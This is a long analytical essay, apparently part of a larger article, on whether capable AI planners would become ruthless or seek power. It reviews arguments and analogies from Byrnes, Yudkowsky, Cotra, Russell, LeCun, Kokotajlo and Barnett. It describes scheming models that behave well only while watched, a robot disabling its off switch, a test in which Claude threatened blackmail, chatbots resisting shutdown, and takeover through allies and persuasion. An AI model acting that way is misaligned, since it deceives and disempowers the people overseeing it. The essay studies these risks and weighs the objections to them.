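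A con man understands his victims very well. He knows that a widow wants to keep her savings, and he uses that knowledge to take them. An AI system could likewise understand perfectly what people want and still give it no weight, so its danger need not come from misunderstanding. This answers a common objection, which the psychologist Steven Pinker makes in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018). Pinker finds it absurd that an AI system could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings, because working out what a speaker means is itself part of intelligence.

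Byrnes bases his prediction that AI systems will be ruthless on his argument about planning algorithms. He doesn't rely on the con man as evidence for it, and the example doesn't provide any. He notes that a larger group of worried people, who put the chance of human extinction from AI between 5% and 50%, do not expect ruthlessness by default. They also know that sociopaths exist, but they disagree with him about how developers will build AI and what training will do.

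In a chatroom conversation with Yudkowsky that followed the 2021 debates, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the example of a child whose parents punish him for stealing. In the story they discussed, the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", which produce the same behaviour as long as somebody is watching. Most people acquire at least some real aversion to stealing, which grows into a sense of ethics, but a few learn only to avoid getting caught. The child stands for an AI system in training, the punishment for a low score, and adulthood with absolute power for a superintelligent system that nobody can correct.

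Alexander also suggested how most children might learn the better lesson. Suppose that, to a five-year-old, a stolen biscuit is worth 1 and being punished is worth −5. He steals only when he thinks nobody will notice, but he is a bad judge of this, and his parents catch him 60% of the time. Stealing carefully is then worth 1 − 0.6 × 5 = −2 on average, so he settles on never stealing, which is worth 0. At fifteen he could avoid detection 90% of the time, which would make a theft worth 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, but he never finds this out because he stopped experimenting years ago.

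Yudkowsky doesn't think children learn honesty this way. If they do, people are honest partly because they were poor planners when they learned the rule, which would be bad news for AI. A language model learns a great deal about people, including what they notice, before its developers begin to reward or penalise its actions, so it might never go through a stage in which careful cheating reliably fails.

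Ajeya Cotra's analogy is about selection instead of upbringing. *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) imagines a very rich eight-year-old who has to hire an adult to run everything. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* retells the story with more detail. The adult will choose the child's school and invest the child's fortune. The child can set a work trial or an interview but can't see CVs or ask for references. Some applicants are *saints*, who really want to help. Others are *sycophants*, who want to please the child now, even if it does harm later. The rest are *schemers*, who want the money and power for themselves.

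The child stands for the developers, the trial for training and testing, and the applicants for the different models that training could produce. All three kinds may do equally well in the trial. If 60 saints, 20 sycophants and 20 schemers all pass, the child has a 20% chance of hiring a schemer, the same as without the trial. If a better trial exposes half of the schemers and nobody else, the chance falls to 10 in 90, or about 11%.

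Cotra's analogy shows how good results in training can fail to reveal a bad motive. It gives no reason to think that 20 of every 100 possible models are schemers, rather than two or 80, and optimists and pessimists disagree about that number. The analogy also leaves out that developers train a model from the beginning and can examine it while it is still too weak to deceive them, which is closer to raising the future employee than to interviewing adult strangers.

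Schemers also need more planning skill than sycophants. A sycophant only has to predict what will please the child today, while a schemer has to see that behaving well today will bring control of the fortune later, and then keep behaving well until then. An applicant therefore needs a long planning horizon to be a schemer, although plenty of saints have one too.

### Whether people seek power because they evolved to

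Pinker thinks that people who fear AI mistake the desire to dominate, which humans evolved, for a part of intelligence. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and says the goal has to come from somewhere else. He attributes despots and psychopathic killers to natural selection, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate". He adds that prophets of disaster rarely imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

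*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, supports the same view with examples from other animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though the males occasionally fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking is more closely related to testosterone than to intelligence. They add that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

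The comparison between the sexes is the best part of this argument. Male and female elephants presumably differ little in intelligence, so intelligence can't explain why only the males fight for rank. According to *The Selfish Machine*, optimists conclude from the same reasoning that we might have to fear intelligent aliens, which would have evolved and might share our vices, but not an intelligence we had built ourselves.

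All this evidence, however, concerns a *desire* for dominance, which the argument from planning doesn't need. Russell made this point in the public online exchange that followed the article, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He modeled his coffee robot as a small Markov decision process in which a person might switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. If the person interferes with probability q, leaving the person alone yields an expected 1 − q coffees and pressing the button yields 1, so the robot presses it whenever q is above zero. As Russell said, it does so without any hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

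LeCun answered that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards, any more than carmakers would leave out the brakes. A safeguard is easy to add in Russell's example. If the designers subtract a penalty k for pressing the button, the robot presses it only when q is greater than k, so a penalty worth more than one coffee always keeps the robot from pressing it. Russell replied that changing the problem doesn't make his answer to the original problem wrong.

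Zador objected that killing people would be a poor strategy anyway, because they would retaliate. A robot powerful enough to withstand retaliation would have many other ways to protect itself, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. A penalty for pressing the button would not prevent the robot from using the force field.

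LeCun then mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. He meant this as an example of people correcting a bad objective. Russell took it as proof that a company had given the wrong objective to a system that affected billions of people. Both readings are fair, since the company did fix the problem, but only after running the system with that objective. It could fix the problem because the system didn't resist.

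LeCun claimed that instrumental goals influence behaviour much less than hard-wired ones do, and asked how else one could explain why orangutans don't try to dominate. If planning were enough to produce power-seeking, clever animals without an instinct for dominance should show some signs of it. But a solitary orangutan would gain little from ruling other orangutans, and probably can't make plans that run for years. The instrumental argument gives reason to expect power-seeking only when power would help and the planner can work out how to get it, so orangutans are weak evidence either way.

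Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the exchange, thought the disagreement came down to whether people can make AI systems' goals match their own. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, and that Russell would not, because the remaining risk was to everyone's survival. Turner later complained in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* that the discussion was confused. He thought the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it, given their beliefs about the goals the system might have. Russell's example shows that a system can seek power without having evolved to, and the elephants show that intelligent creatures need not want it, but neither example gives a probability.

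Some people who accept the planning argument still talk about AI in ways that invite Pinker's objection. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot that its company was shutting it down. "They want to survive like we do," Hinton concluded. When the reporter asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he instead gave an argument that doesn't depend on any resemblance to us: any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

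A newer version of the evolutionary objection does address the planning argument. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* accepts that the argument requires no malice, but claims that it tacitly assumes a humanlike kind of goal, one that persists in every situation. A chess program doesn't resist being turned off just before checkmate. The essay recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running and until someone gives them new instructions. It also suggests setting a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown in any way.

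The chess program is weak support because it can act only on the board. The suggested rule is also flawed. A system that expects to get zero if somebody shuts it down gets zero whether it obeys or resists, so the rule gives it no reason to obey. If its overseers miss some kinds of resistance, it has a reason to resist quietly. But the essay is right that a goal limited to the present task gives a system less reason to protect itself than an unlimited goal does. The essay also concedes that robots competing and reproducing without human control would probably evolve to resist being switched off.

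### Ngo and Yudkowsky on what evolution explains

In September 2021, Ngo raised a more limited version of the objection with Yudkowsky. He thought people want to take over the world mainly because this resembles things they evolved to do, such as taking over their tribe. Human ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings, and their societies rewarded those who sought power. The human genome is also too small to pass on what parents know, so each child has to learn about the world again. Ngo thought this had made people better at new tasks and more inclined to pursue goals. Evolution had done very little to make brains good at science. He therefore argued that it should be easier to build an AI system that equals Einstein at science than one that is equally good at taking over the world.

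In the transcript of his discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky accepts most of these facts and agrees, in a broad sense, that the scientist would be easier to build. His only objection is that resemblance to what people evolved to do isn't the whole explanation, and Ngo immediately agrees. Yudkowsky says that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

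Yudkowsky expects scientific skill to spill over into other abilities because they use the same kind of thinking. People evolved to chip stone axes and deal with one another, and they use the same brains to prove theorems. He compares this to driving. Somebody could build a system that never drives a blue car, but training it to drive red cars well would give it nearly everything it needed to drive blue ones. He thought a system with modest general ability, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

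Ngo's claim was mostly about motive, but the car comparison is about ability, and a system that could drive blue cars might have no interest in doing so. To get from ability to motive, Yudkowsky needs the argument that power is useful for almost any large goal, and he applied it to people too. When Jaan Tallinn, another participant, suggested in a comment that differences between men and women might support Ngo's claim, Yudkowsky answered that men may want to take over the world "for nonsmart reasons", but that men and women who are smart enough follow the same reasoning. He named one woman as an example, which is weak evidence for a claim about smart people in general.

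Human Progress makes a related concession in a footnote. After quoting Pinker's joke that women are already an advanced intelligence free of the urge to conquer, it acknowledges that women also have a strong instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone interfere with their life goals. So the desire to rule others, which varies a great deal between people, is distinct from resistance to interference, which is nearly universal and matters most to someone trying to switch off an AI. But evolution could have produced this resistance without any planning, so the fact that it is common in people doesn't show that planning causes it.

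### Why most capable people are not ruthless

The fictional optimist in Byrnes's dialogue points out that nearly all the minds anyone has met, human or artificial, are not ruthless sociopaths. Surgeons, engineers and chess champions plan very well, and hardly any of them would poison a rival. If strong planning led to ruthlessness, it would be hard to explain why so few of them are ruthless.

Byrnes agrees that people are powerful planners and mostly not ruthless. He explains this by *social instincts*, inborn tendencies to care about other people and about what they think of us. He says evolution specifically selected for these instincts, and nobody yet knows how to give an AI planner anything similar. He thinks a workable method probably exists, because people are suggestive evidence that a powerful planner doesn't have to be ruthless. But he isn't certain, since making a nice human may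 require a human body and years of growing up in a human community.

His explanation is an important concession, because if social instincts can restrain a planner as capable as a person, then strong planning doesn't produce ruthlessness on its own, and another part of the system can prevent it. The disagreement is then about how hard it is to give an AI such a part.

Yudkowsky thinks it is very hard, and he uses an old comparison to explain why in his conversation with Alexander. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather. The design of the coat is in the animal, not in the cold. The animal is born able to sense the cold and respond to it, which takes more inborn machinery than growing the same coat all year round. An animal of another species may simply freeze. In the same way, Yudkowsky argues, parents who punish stealing set off the development of something that human children already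 have the parts for, rather than putting morality into an empty mind. An AI system could receive the same punishments and learn something quite different.

He gave two pieces of evidence that children have such parts. The first was that the Soviets tried to raise a new kind of human being by training children, and the children grew up much like anyone else. The second was the Wason selection task, a reasoning puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do better when the rule is about catching cheats than when it is about letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Yudkowsky says the usual explanation is that people have an inborn ability to detect cheating.

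The Soviet example is weak evidence because it wasn't a controlled experiment. The card puzzle supports an inborn ability to notice when others cheat, which is not the same as an inborn reluctance to cheat. Yudkowsky also said he had heard that children in fairly bad circumstances can still develop empathy, but that he hadn't seen very formal experiments. Together, these points make it likely that upbringing shapes dispositions children already have, but they don't show that only evolution could produce those dispositions.

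Yudkowsky also estimated how little genetic information evolution had for wiring the brain. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each one of four kinds, which amounts to about 750 megabytes. If 90% of that does nothing, and a tenth of the rest specifies how the brain is wired, the instructions take up 7.5 megabytes, for a brain with some 100 trillion connections. Evolution therefore had to build new instincts from existing parts, with few added instructions. People already predicted what others would do by imagining themselves in their place. A small addition made them feel some of what they imagined, so that they wince when somebody else drops a rock on his foot. This helped them do favours and build goodwill.

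Alexander asked why engineers couldn't find out how evolution did this and then copy the design. Yudkowsky answered that nothing anyone does with present training methods, which adjust an enormous network to improve its score, will produce something like a human with 7.5 megabytes of wiring and a childhood. In people, evolution shaped the learner, which then learned from its parents, but in a neural network one training process has to do both jobs. This makes it unlikely that AI systems will acquire human instincts the way humans do, though it doesn't rule out another route to a similar result.

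People also behave well because they want others to approve of them and because they fear punishment. LeCun emphasized this in the 2019 debate, saying that laws and the desire for social acceptance create instrumental goals such as not stealing, and that humanity has dealt with badly aligned people, companies and governments this way for millennia. He expected AI systems to be easier to control, since engineers can change their objectives directly.

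Alexander's sociopath learned not to steal as an instrumental goal, a way to avoid punishment, and that goal lasts only while punishment is likely. Commenters on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argued over how much of human decency is like this. One thought it would be good news if people really were mostly sociopaths, because our laws would then be restraining us remarkably well and might restrain AI too. Another replied that laws barely restrain human sociopaths who are bad at evading them, and that even ordinary people are often ruthless when they have a lot of power. That would suggest that many people hold back partly out of concern for others and partly out of caution, and these motives are hard to tell apart in someone who could always be punished.

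### Whether language models can learn restraint from people

A language model has no evolved instincts, but it learns by imitating people who do, and even Byrnes grants that this keeps today's models from being ruthless by default. So developers already use at least one method that produces humanlike restraint without repeating evolution. They train models on millions of descriptions of decent behavior, rather than putting them in situations where decency would be useful and hoping it appears. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes the fur-coat comparison to show that AI systems must lack what decency requires.

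Byrnes expects long learning from results to dilute this restraint. One of his readers drew a different lesson from human beings. People also learn throughout their lives, and much of what they learn is about getting results. But they interpret new experiences through the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. They also tend to choose goals that fit their values, and they often notice when achieving a goal has harmed something they care about more. The reader suggested that an AI system with a decent character might judge its new habits by that character, as people judge theirs by their social instincts.

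This is a plausible account of how restraint could survive, but nobody in the discussion offered evidence that it happens in AI systems. Even people sometimes lose their restraint. A salesman may start with scruples and lose them gradually, without noticing a large gap between what he does and what he believes.

Models that imitate people also copy their faults. In one test, the model Claude threatened to blackmail an executive. Human Progress explains the threat as a kind of role-play, since Claude had absorbed how scheming people behave in stories of office intrigue. The essay treats this as much less alarming than a real wish to survive, but still advises against giving today's AI agents free access to email and bank accounts, because role-play can have the same effects as deception.

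### What psychologists find in psychopaths

"Sociopath" is now mostly an everyday word. Psychologists study *psychopathy*, a personality pattern that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. One of Byrnes's commenters put sociopaths at about 10% of the population, but published estimates of psychopathy are lower. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated a rate of 4.5%. With the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised, the standard clinical instrument, the estimate was 1.2%.

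The checklist shows why the analogy fits badly. An assessor gives a person 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits, and researchers commonly use 30 out of 40 as the threshold for psychopathy. The traits include lack of empathy and a habit of conning people, but also impulsivity and a lack of realistic long-term goals, so planning badly can raise a person's score. Bad planning isn't required, though, because somebody with no points for those last two traits could still score 36.

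Studies of planning ability also support this. Morgan and Lilienfeld (2000) reviewed 39 studies of antisocial behaviour and *executive function*, the mental skills people use to plan and to control impulses. Across 4,589 participants, the antisocial groups scored 0.62 standard deviations below the comparison groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average member of an antisocial group did worse than about 73% of the comparison groups' members. Many of the antisocial groups consisted of offenders or delinquents in general, so the result isn't specific to psychopaths.

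However, psychopaths can be calculating when they commit serious violence. In *In Cold Blood* (2002), Woodworth and Porter examined the crimes of 125 people imprisoned for homicide in Canada. They classed 93.3% of the killings by psychopaths as mainly instrumental, compared with 48.4% of those by other offenders. An instrumental killing is one where the killer is after something else, such as money, and is not just reacting to a provocation. Such a killing can still be poorly planned. Studies of prisoners also miss ruthless people who planned well enough to stay out of prison, so they may make ruthless people look like worse planners than they are.

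These findings count against the word "sociopath" more than against Byrnes's argument, which requires only indifference. An AI system could be indifferent without being impulsive. The analogy does lose some of its intuitive force, because a reader who pictures a brilliant, patient and entirely callous mastermind is picturing someone unusual even among psychopaths. The findings also suggest that the harm done by human psychopaths is a poor guide to what a callous AI system could do. Many psychopaths fail because they act on impulse or don't think ahead, and developers are working hard to remove those weaknesses from AI systems.

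### Skill and concern for others

How well people plan and how much they care about others vary independently. A gifted surgeon may be kind, and a callous thief may be bad at planning. This part of the analogy with people holds up, and it counts against the comfortable ideas that a very intelligent system would naturally come to care about us and that a system without hatred couldn't hurt us. It equally counts against the idea that better planning eliminates concern for others.

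But all the people in these comparisons, including the psychopaths, have human brains and had some kind of childhood, so they share most of their makeup. A trained AI system's concerns come from the text it learned to predict, the behaviour its developers rewarded and whatever character they tried to give it. We therefore can't use the proportion of psychopaths among people, whether 1.2% or 4.5%, to estimate the proportion among AI systems. That proportion could be anywhere from almost none to almost all, depending on the training method.

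Alexander's example of the child suggests how to test which rule an AI system has acquired. "Don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing" lead to different behaviour only when the child believes that nobody will find out. A researcher therefore has to give the system something to gain by breaking the rule, and vary whether it expects anyone to notice.

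## Human dominance and conquest as an analogy for the power of planning

To illustrate how much a planner could achieve, writers on AI mostly use the power people have over other animals and the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the sixteenth century. Unlike the comparisons to the con man and the sociopath, these examples do not illustrate what a planner might want, and they cannot show that an AI system would want to conquer anything.

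### People and other animals

People decide where tigers live, even though tigers are stronger. Arbital attributes this power to planning, which it treats as the reason humans have "enough cognitive capability to be dangerous". Hunters can dig a pit today on a path that deer will take next week. The deer can't work out what the pit is for, so running faster than the hunters doesn't help them. People have also wiped out species they had nothing against by clearing forests for farmland, which fits the claim that a planner can do great harm without malice.

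But planning is only one of the differences between people and tigers. People also have hands and language, cooperate in large groups, and learn from earlier generations. Arbital doesn't separate the contribution of planning from that of these other traits, and there is no other equally dominant species to compare people with.

### Three small expeditions

Conquests allow a closer comparison because both sides had human brains. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, collected three cases in which a small force quickly took control of places with far more people and wealth.

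| Commander | Years | His own men | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | 1519–1521 | about 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | the Aztec empire, several million people | captured the capital |
| Francisco Pizarro | from 1532 | 168 | the Inca empire, much bigger than the Aztec | captured the emperor, then the capital |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | 1506–1513 | usually about 1,000 | wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | captured strategic ports |

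Kokotajlo said in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that he was arguing against a simple model of takeover. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with very little money, so it would need godlike abilities to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors had no such abilities. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many of the Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did.

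Kokotajlo therefore thinks that technology explains only part of their success, and that the rest came from better strategy and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it, and left, even though they would have known the country much better than Cortés did. This is a guess, and he says that he isn't a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

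### Allies and disease

Historians would correct the first row of the table. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, knowledge of the country, food, and a safe place to retreat.

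The historian Matthew Restall writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that Spaniards made up less than 1% of the force that besieged the Aztec capital. He describes a battle in late June 1521 in which the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, roughly a tenth of the company. Tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies then went home and returned in July, when the defenders were losing. After the city fell, the Spaniards, who numbered about 1,000, were still very far from controlling Mexico, and their wars there continued for another 26 years.

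Disease also helped the invaders. The defenders of the capital were suffering from smallpox and starvation during the siege, and Pizarro reached the Incas during a plague and a civil war. SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's book on the conquest lists five factors that he thinks explain the outcome, starting with epidemic disease and then divisions among the native peoples. After readers brought up disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this qualification after reading three long history books. Afonso's case partly supports him, since Afonso benefited from neither plague nor civil war. But Afonso also had local allies, and he was trying to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire.

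It is also hard to say how often such expeditions succeeded. When a listener asked about failures, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved. Pizarro and Cortés nearly starved as well.

Kokotajlo's talk accounts for the conquerors' allies by describing conquest as a diplomatic process, in which each victory brings in people who will help with the next one. A small force then doesn't have to be stronger than everyone else combined, but it needs an advantage that makes it worth joining and a population with quarrels it can exploit. Applied to AI, this changes how a system might take control more than it changes the outcome. Kokotajlo suggests imagining people fighting other people who have AI advisers, and the advisers ending up in charge. Accounting for allies does lower the estimate of danger a little, because a system that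 depends on human allies can fail if people refuse to join it.

### Culture and individual intelligence

Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors were better strategists because they had more experience of conquest. Pizarro presumably learned from Cortés, and the Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a century. The conquerors got most of this skill from other people, which suggests that their power came less from individual intelligence than from what their societies had learned.

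Many scholars, including the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, argue that humans differ from chimpanzees less in individual intelligence than in their far greater ability to pass on knowledge. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use this view to counter the fear that AI systems will come to stand above people as people stand above animals. Newton need not have been cleverer than Archimedes to achieve more, because he lived later and had more knowledge to build on. Barak and Edelman credit the scientific revolution with raising economic output about 10,000-fold without any improvement in people's brains, though output is hard to compare across such different times.

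If they are right, a single brilliant AI system cut off from everything would be about as powerful as Newton on a desert island. But AI systems can accumulate knowledge too. A language model begins with a large part of what people have written down. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about two million *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a year, and that future systems will train on about a trillion. By that estimate a system's training covers 500,000 years of a worker's reading. (Their essay gives five million, apparently a slip.)

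Copies of a system could also learn from one another. If 1,000 copies each spent a day on a different problem and pooled their results without losing anything, every copy would gain 1,000 days of experience, or nearly three years. People can't absorb a colleague's experience that quickly. But copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots, so 1,000 of them may produce fewer new ideas than 1,000 people. The copies would also need laboratories, factories and bank accounts, which people control.

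The cultural objection is therefore a good reason to worry less about a lone system in a sealed laboratory. For thousands of connected copies, it mainly changes how we should expect them to gain power. They would do so by making and sharing many small discoveries, and would not need a single ingenious plan.

### How far ahead planning pays

Barak and Edelman expect AI systems to surpass people in many technical fields, including software engineering and hacking. Their main objection is that superior intelligence is less of an advantage the longer the plan, because societies are roughly *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences now lead to large differences later. Similarly, a sophisticated weather model easily beats a simple rule for the next few days, but much further ahead it does hardly better than the seasonal average.

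A small calculation shows why. Suppose a planner's estimate of the present is off by 1%, and the error doubles with every step it looks ahead. After seven steps the error exceeds 100%, and the prediction is useless. If the initial estimate were 1,000 times more accurate, the error would start at 0.001% and pass 100% after 17 steps. The thousandfold improvement adds only ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Adding ten more would take another thousandfold improvement.

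Barak and Edelman conclude that AI will make a much better engineer than chief executive. They imagine a company run entirely by AI competing with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and they doubt that the all-AI company would have much of an advantage. Similarly, a hostile system with long-term goals would face people equipped with powerful AI tools, which might, for example, help them make important computers much harder to hack.

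As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite cognitive tests that the Swedish army gave to men entering service. Those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored higher, at about 1.2, but earned a third as much. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers. But executives' average scores also rise with company size, starting at about 0.4 for firms with 10 to 24 employees. A comparison among people also can't show what a system far outside the human range would gain.

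The calculation assumes that the planner looks at the world only once. If it looks again after every three steps, its error returns to 1% each time and never exceeds 8%, however long it continues. Cortés worked roughly like this. He had heard rumours of a rich empire but knew little else about Mexico, and he adjusted his plans as he learned more. An unpredictable world also gives a planner more reason to collect money, allies or computing power, which it can do before it knows how it will use them.

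Looking again at the situation helps less if the plan allows only one attempt, or if it involves many people and has to stay secret for years. Barak and Edelman's objection lowers the estimate of danger from elaborate, long-running plots, but it applies much less to a system that takes opportunities as they come. One reader of their essay added that an AI system needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that none does.

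Barak and Edelman also expected that systems would have trouble using rewards to learn to make long plans. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 0.6% of attempts get through 100 steps, so a system rewarded only at the end has very few successes to learn from. But since they wrote, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown quickly.

### Forecasting and persuasion in 2026

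Planning requires prediction, so recent forecasting contests test part of this argument. Metaculus (2026), which hosts such contests, reported in February that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI caught up sooner on at least some measures. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup on 5 September, and others came second and fifth. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems level with *superforecasters*, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions.

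*Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, cautions that the tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests of people against AI. It attributes AI's success mostly to speed and capacity, since a language model can do in half an hour research that would take the forecaster a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question. These systems still make mistakes with probability and are sometimes overconfident.

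An older result suggests that skill can extend foresight a long way. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. If errors doubled every 30 days, superforecasters would have needed to know the starting conditions 256 times more accurately to gain those 240 days. That is hard to believe, so errors about the events in such contests probably grow more slowly. However, Barak and Edelman were thinking of plans that run for years, and AI systems that only match the best human forecasters can't show how much further ahead a better forecaster could predict.

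A planner also needs to know what will happen *if* somebody does something, which ordinary forecasting questions don't test. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions. Even an accurate conditional forecast may mislead a planner. Rain is more likely on days when people carry umbrellas, but carrying an umbrella doesn't cause rain. Forecasting success is therefore good evidence that AI systems know a great deal about the world, but weaker evidence that they can choose actions that change it.

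The 2026 evidence on persuasion goes more clearly against Barak and Edelman, who doubted that intelligence would help much with manipulating people and gave the example of trying to get a bone from a dog. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

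The experts then received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments, but they still lost. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and human-length messages, the coached experts could match it. Its advantage apparently came from producing a lot of information quickly rather than from long-range strategy. So Barak and Edelman were wrong about persuasion, at least in text, but the result fits their view that AI will be strongest at short tasks. The result also matters for Kokotajlo's version of takeover, in which a small force grows by winning allies, though changing somebody's mind about a political issue is much easier than recruiting them for a coup.

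### Trade and law instead of conquest

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote with Gillen), who had pressed Kokotajlo on disease, thinks conquest is the wrong model altogether. In April 2024 he predicted in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that no single AI system would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects systems with misaligned goals to seek legal rights, get jobs and trade, because trade can make both sides better off. He argues that genetically engineered children who grew up much cleverer than everyone else would also mostly work within existing institutions.

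In a later exchange with Byrnes, Barnett applied this to an AI system whose goal is to acquire paperclips. He argued that a system with roughly human abilities would probably be switched off if it used theft or violence, but that it could buy paperclips if the law let it own property. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued that because war is costly, there is usually some agreement that both sides would prefer, and that rational opponents fight because bargaining breaks down.

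Suppose an AI system and humanity are dividing resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI wins everything with probability p, and each side loses c in the fighting. The AI expects 100p − c from fighting, and humanity expects 100(1 − p) − c. With p = 0.3 and c = 10, these come to 20 and 60, so both sides prefer any agreement that gives the AI between 20 and 40 to fighting. With p = 0.99 and c = 1, the AI expects 98 and humanity expects nothing. Both sides would still prefer some agreements to fighting, but these leave humanity with less than 2.

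In his answer to Barnett, Byrnes argued that once AI systems are strong enough, the bargain amounts to extortion, and it gets worse for people as the AI loses less by fighting and people have less to offer. Some harmful plans also leave no room for bargaining. An AI can't catch a disease, so it might benefit from secretly releasing one, for example if people were managing their side of a contract badly. It couldn't openly offer to refrain in return for payment without revealing its plan.

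His other answer is that plans involving fraud or murder never occur to most people, so they don't have to reject them as too risky. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts he thinks AI will lack by default, especially the wish to look good to people we respect. Laws work because nearly all police officers and judges share that wish. If nobody cared about the rules, the people enforcing them would need watching as closely as everyone else.

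Barnett replied that most social rules come from cultural evolution, and that people follow them because breaking them usually isn't worthwhile. When it is, more people break them, as with students who cheat using ChatGPT, and institutions then adapt to stop it. He thinks AI systems facing similar problems would adopt similar rules. He also expects people to become less of an obstacle as they lose influence, just as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone today, so AI systems would have little reason to attack them. Today's AI systems might also support rules that protect weaker parties, since stronger systems may overtake them.

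The hunter-gatherer example is less reassuring than Barnett intends, because people who don't interfere with anyone can still live on land that others want. His objection does lower the estimated danger while AI systems need people or have reason to fear them, including when a system is about as capable as a person. After that, it mostly changes how AI systems would come to dominate people, from war to a legal bargain on the AI systems' terms.

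The people of Tlaxcala made such a bargain. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies and took control of the whole region. According to Carballo, the Tlaxcalans spent the rest of the century pressing for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", while their soldiers kept helping Spain conquer other peoples.

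## Experiments on how AI systems plan and which means they choose

Whether an AI system could seize opportunities as Cortés did depends partly on how long a task it can complete without help. The best-known measurements come from the research group METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they take people.

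### How long a task AI systems can complete

METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity as fast as they can. It defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

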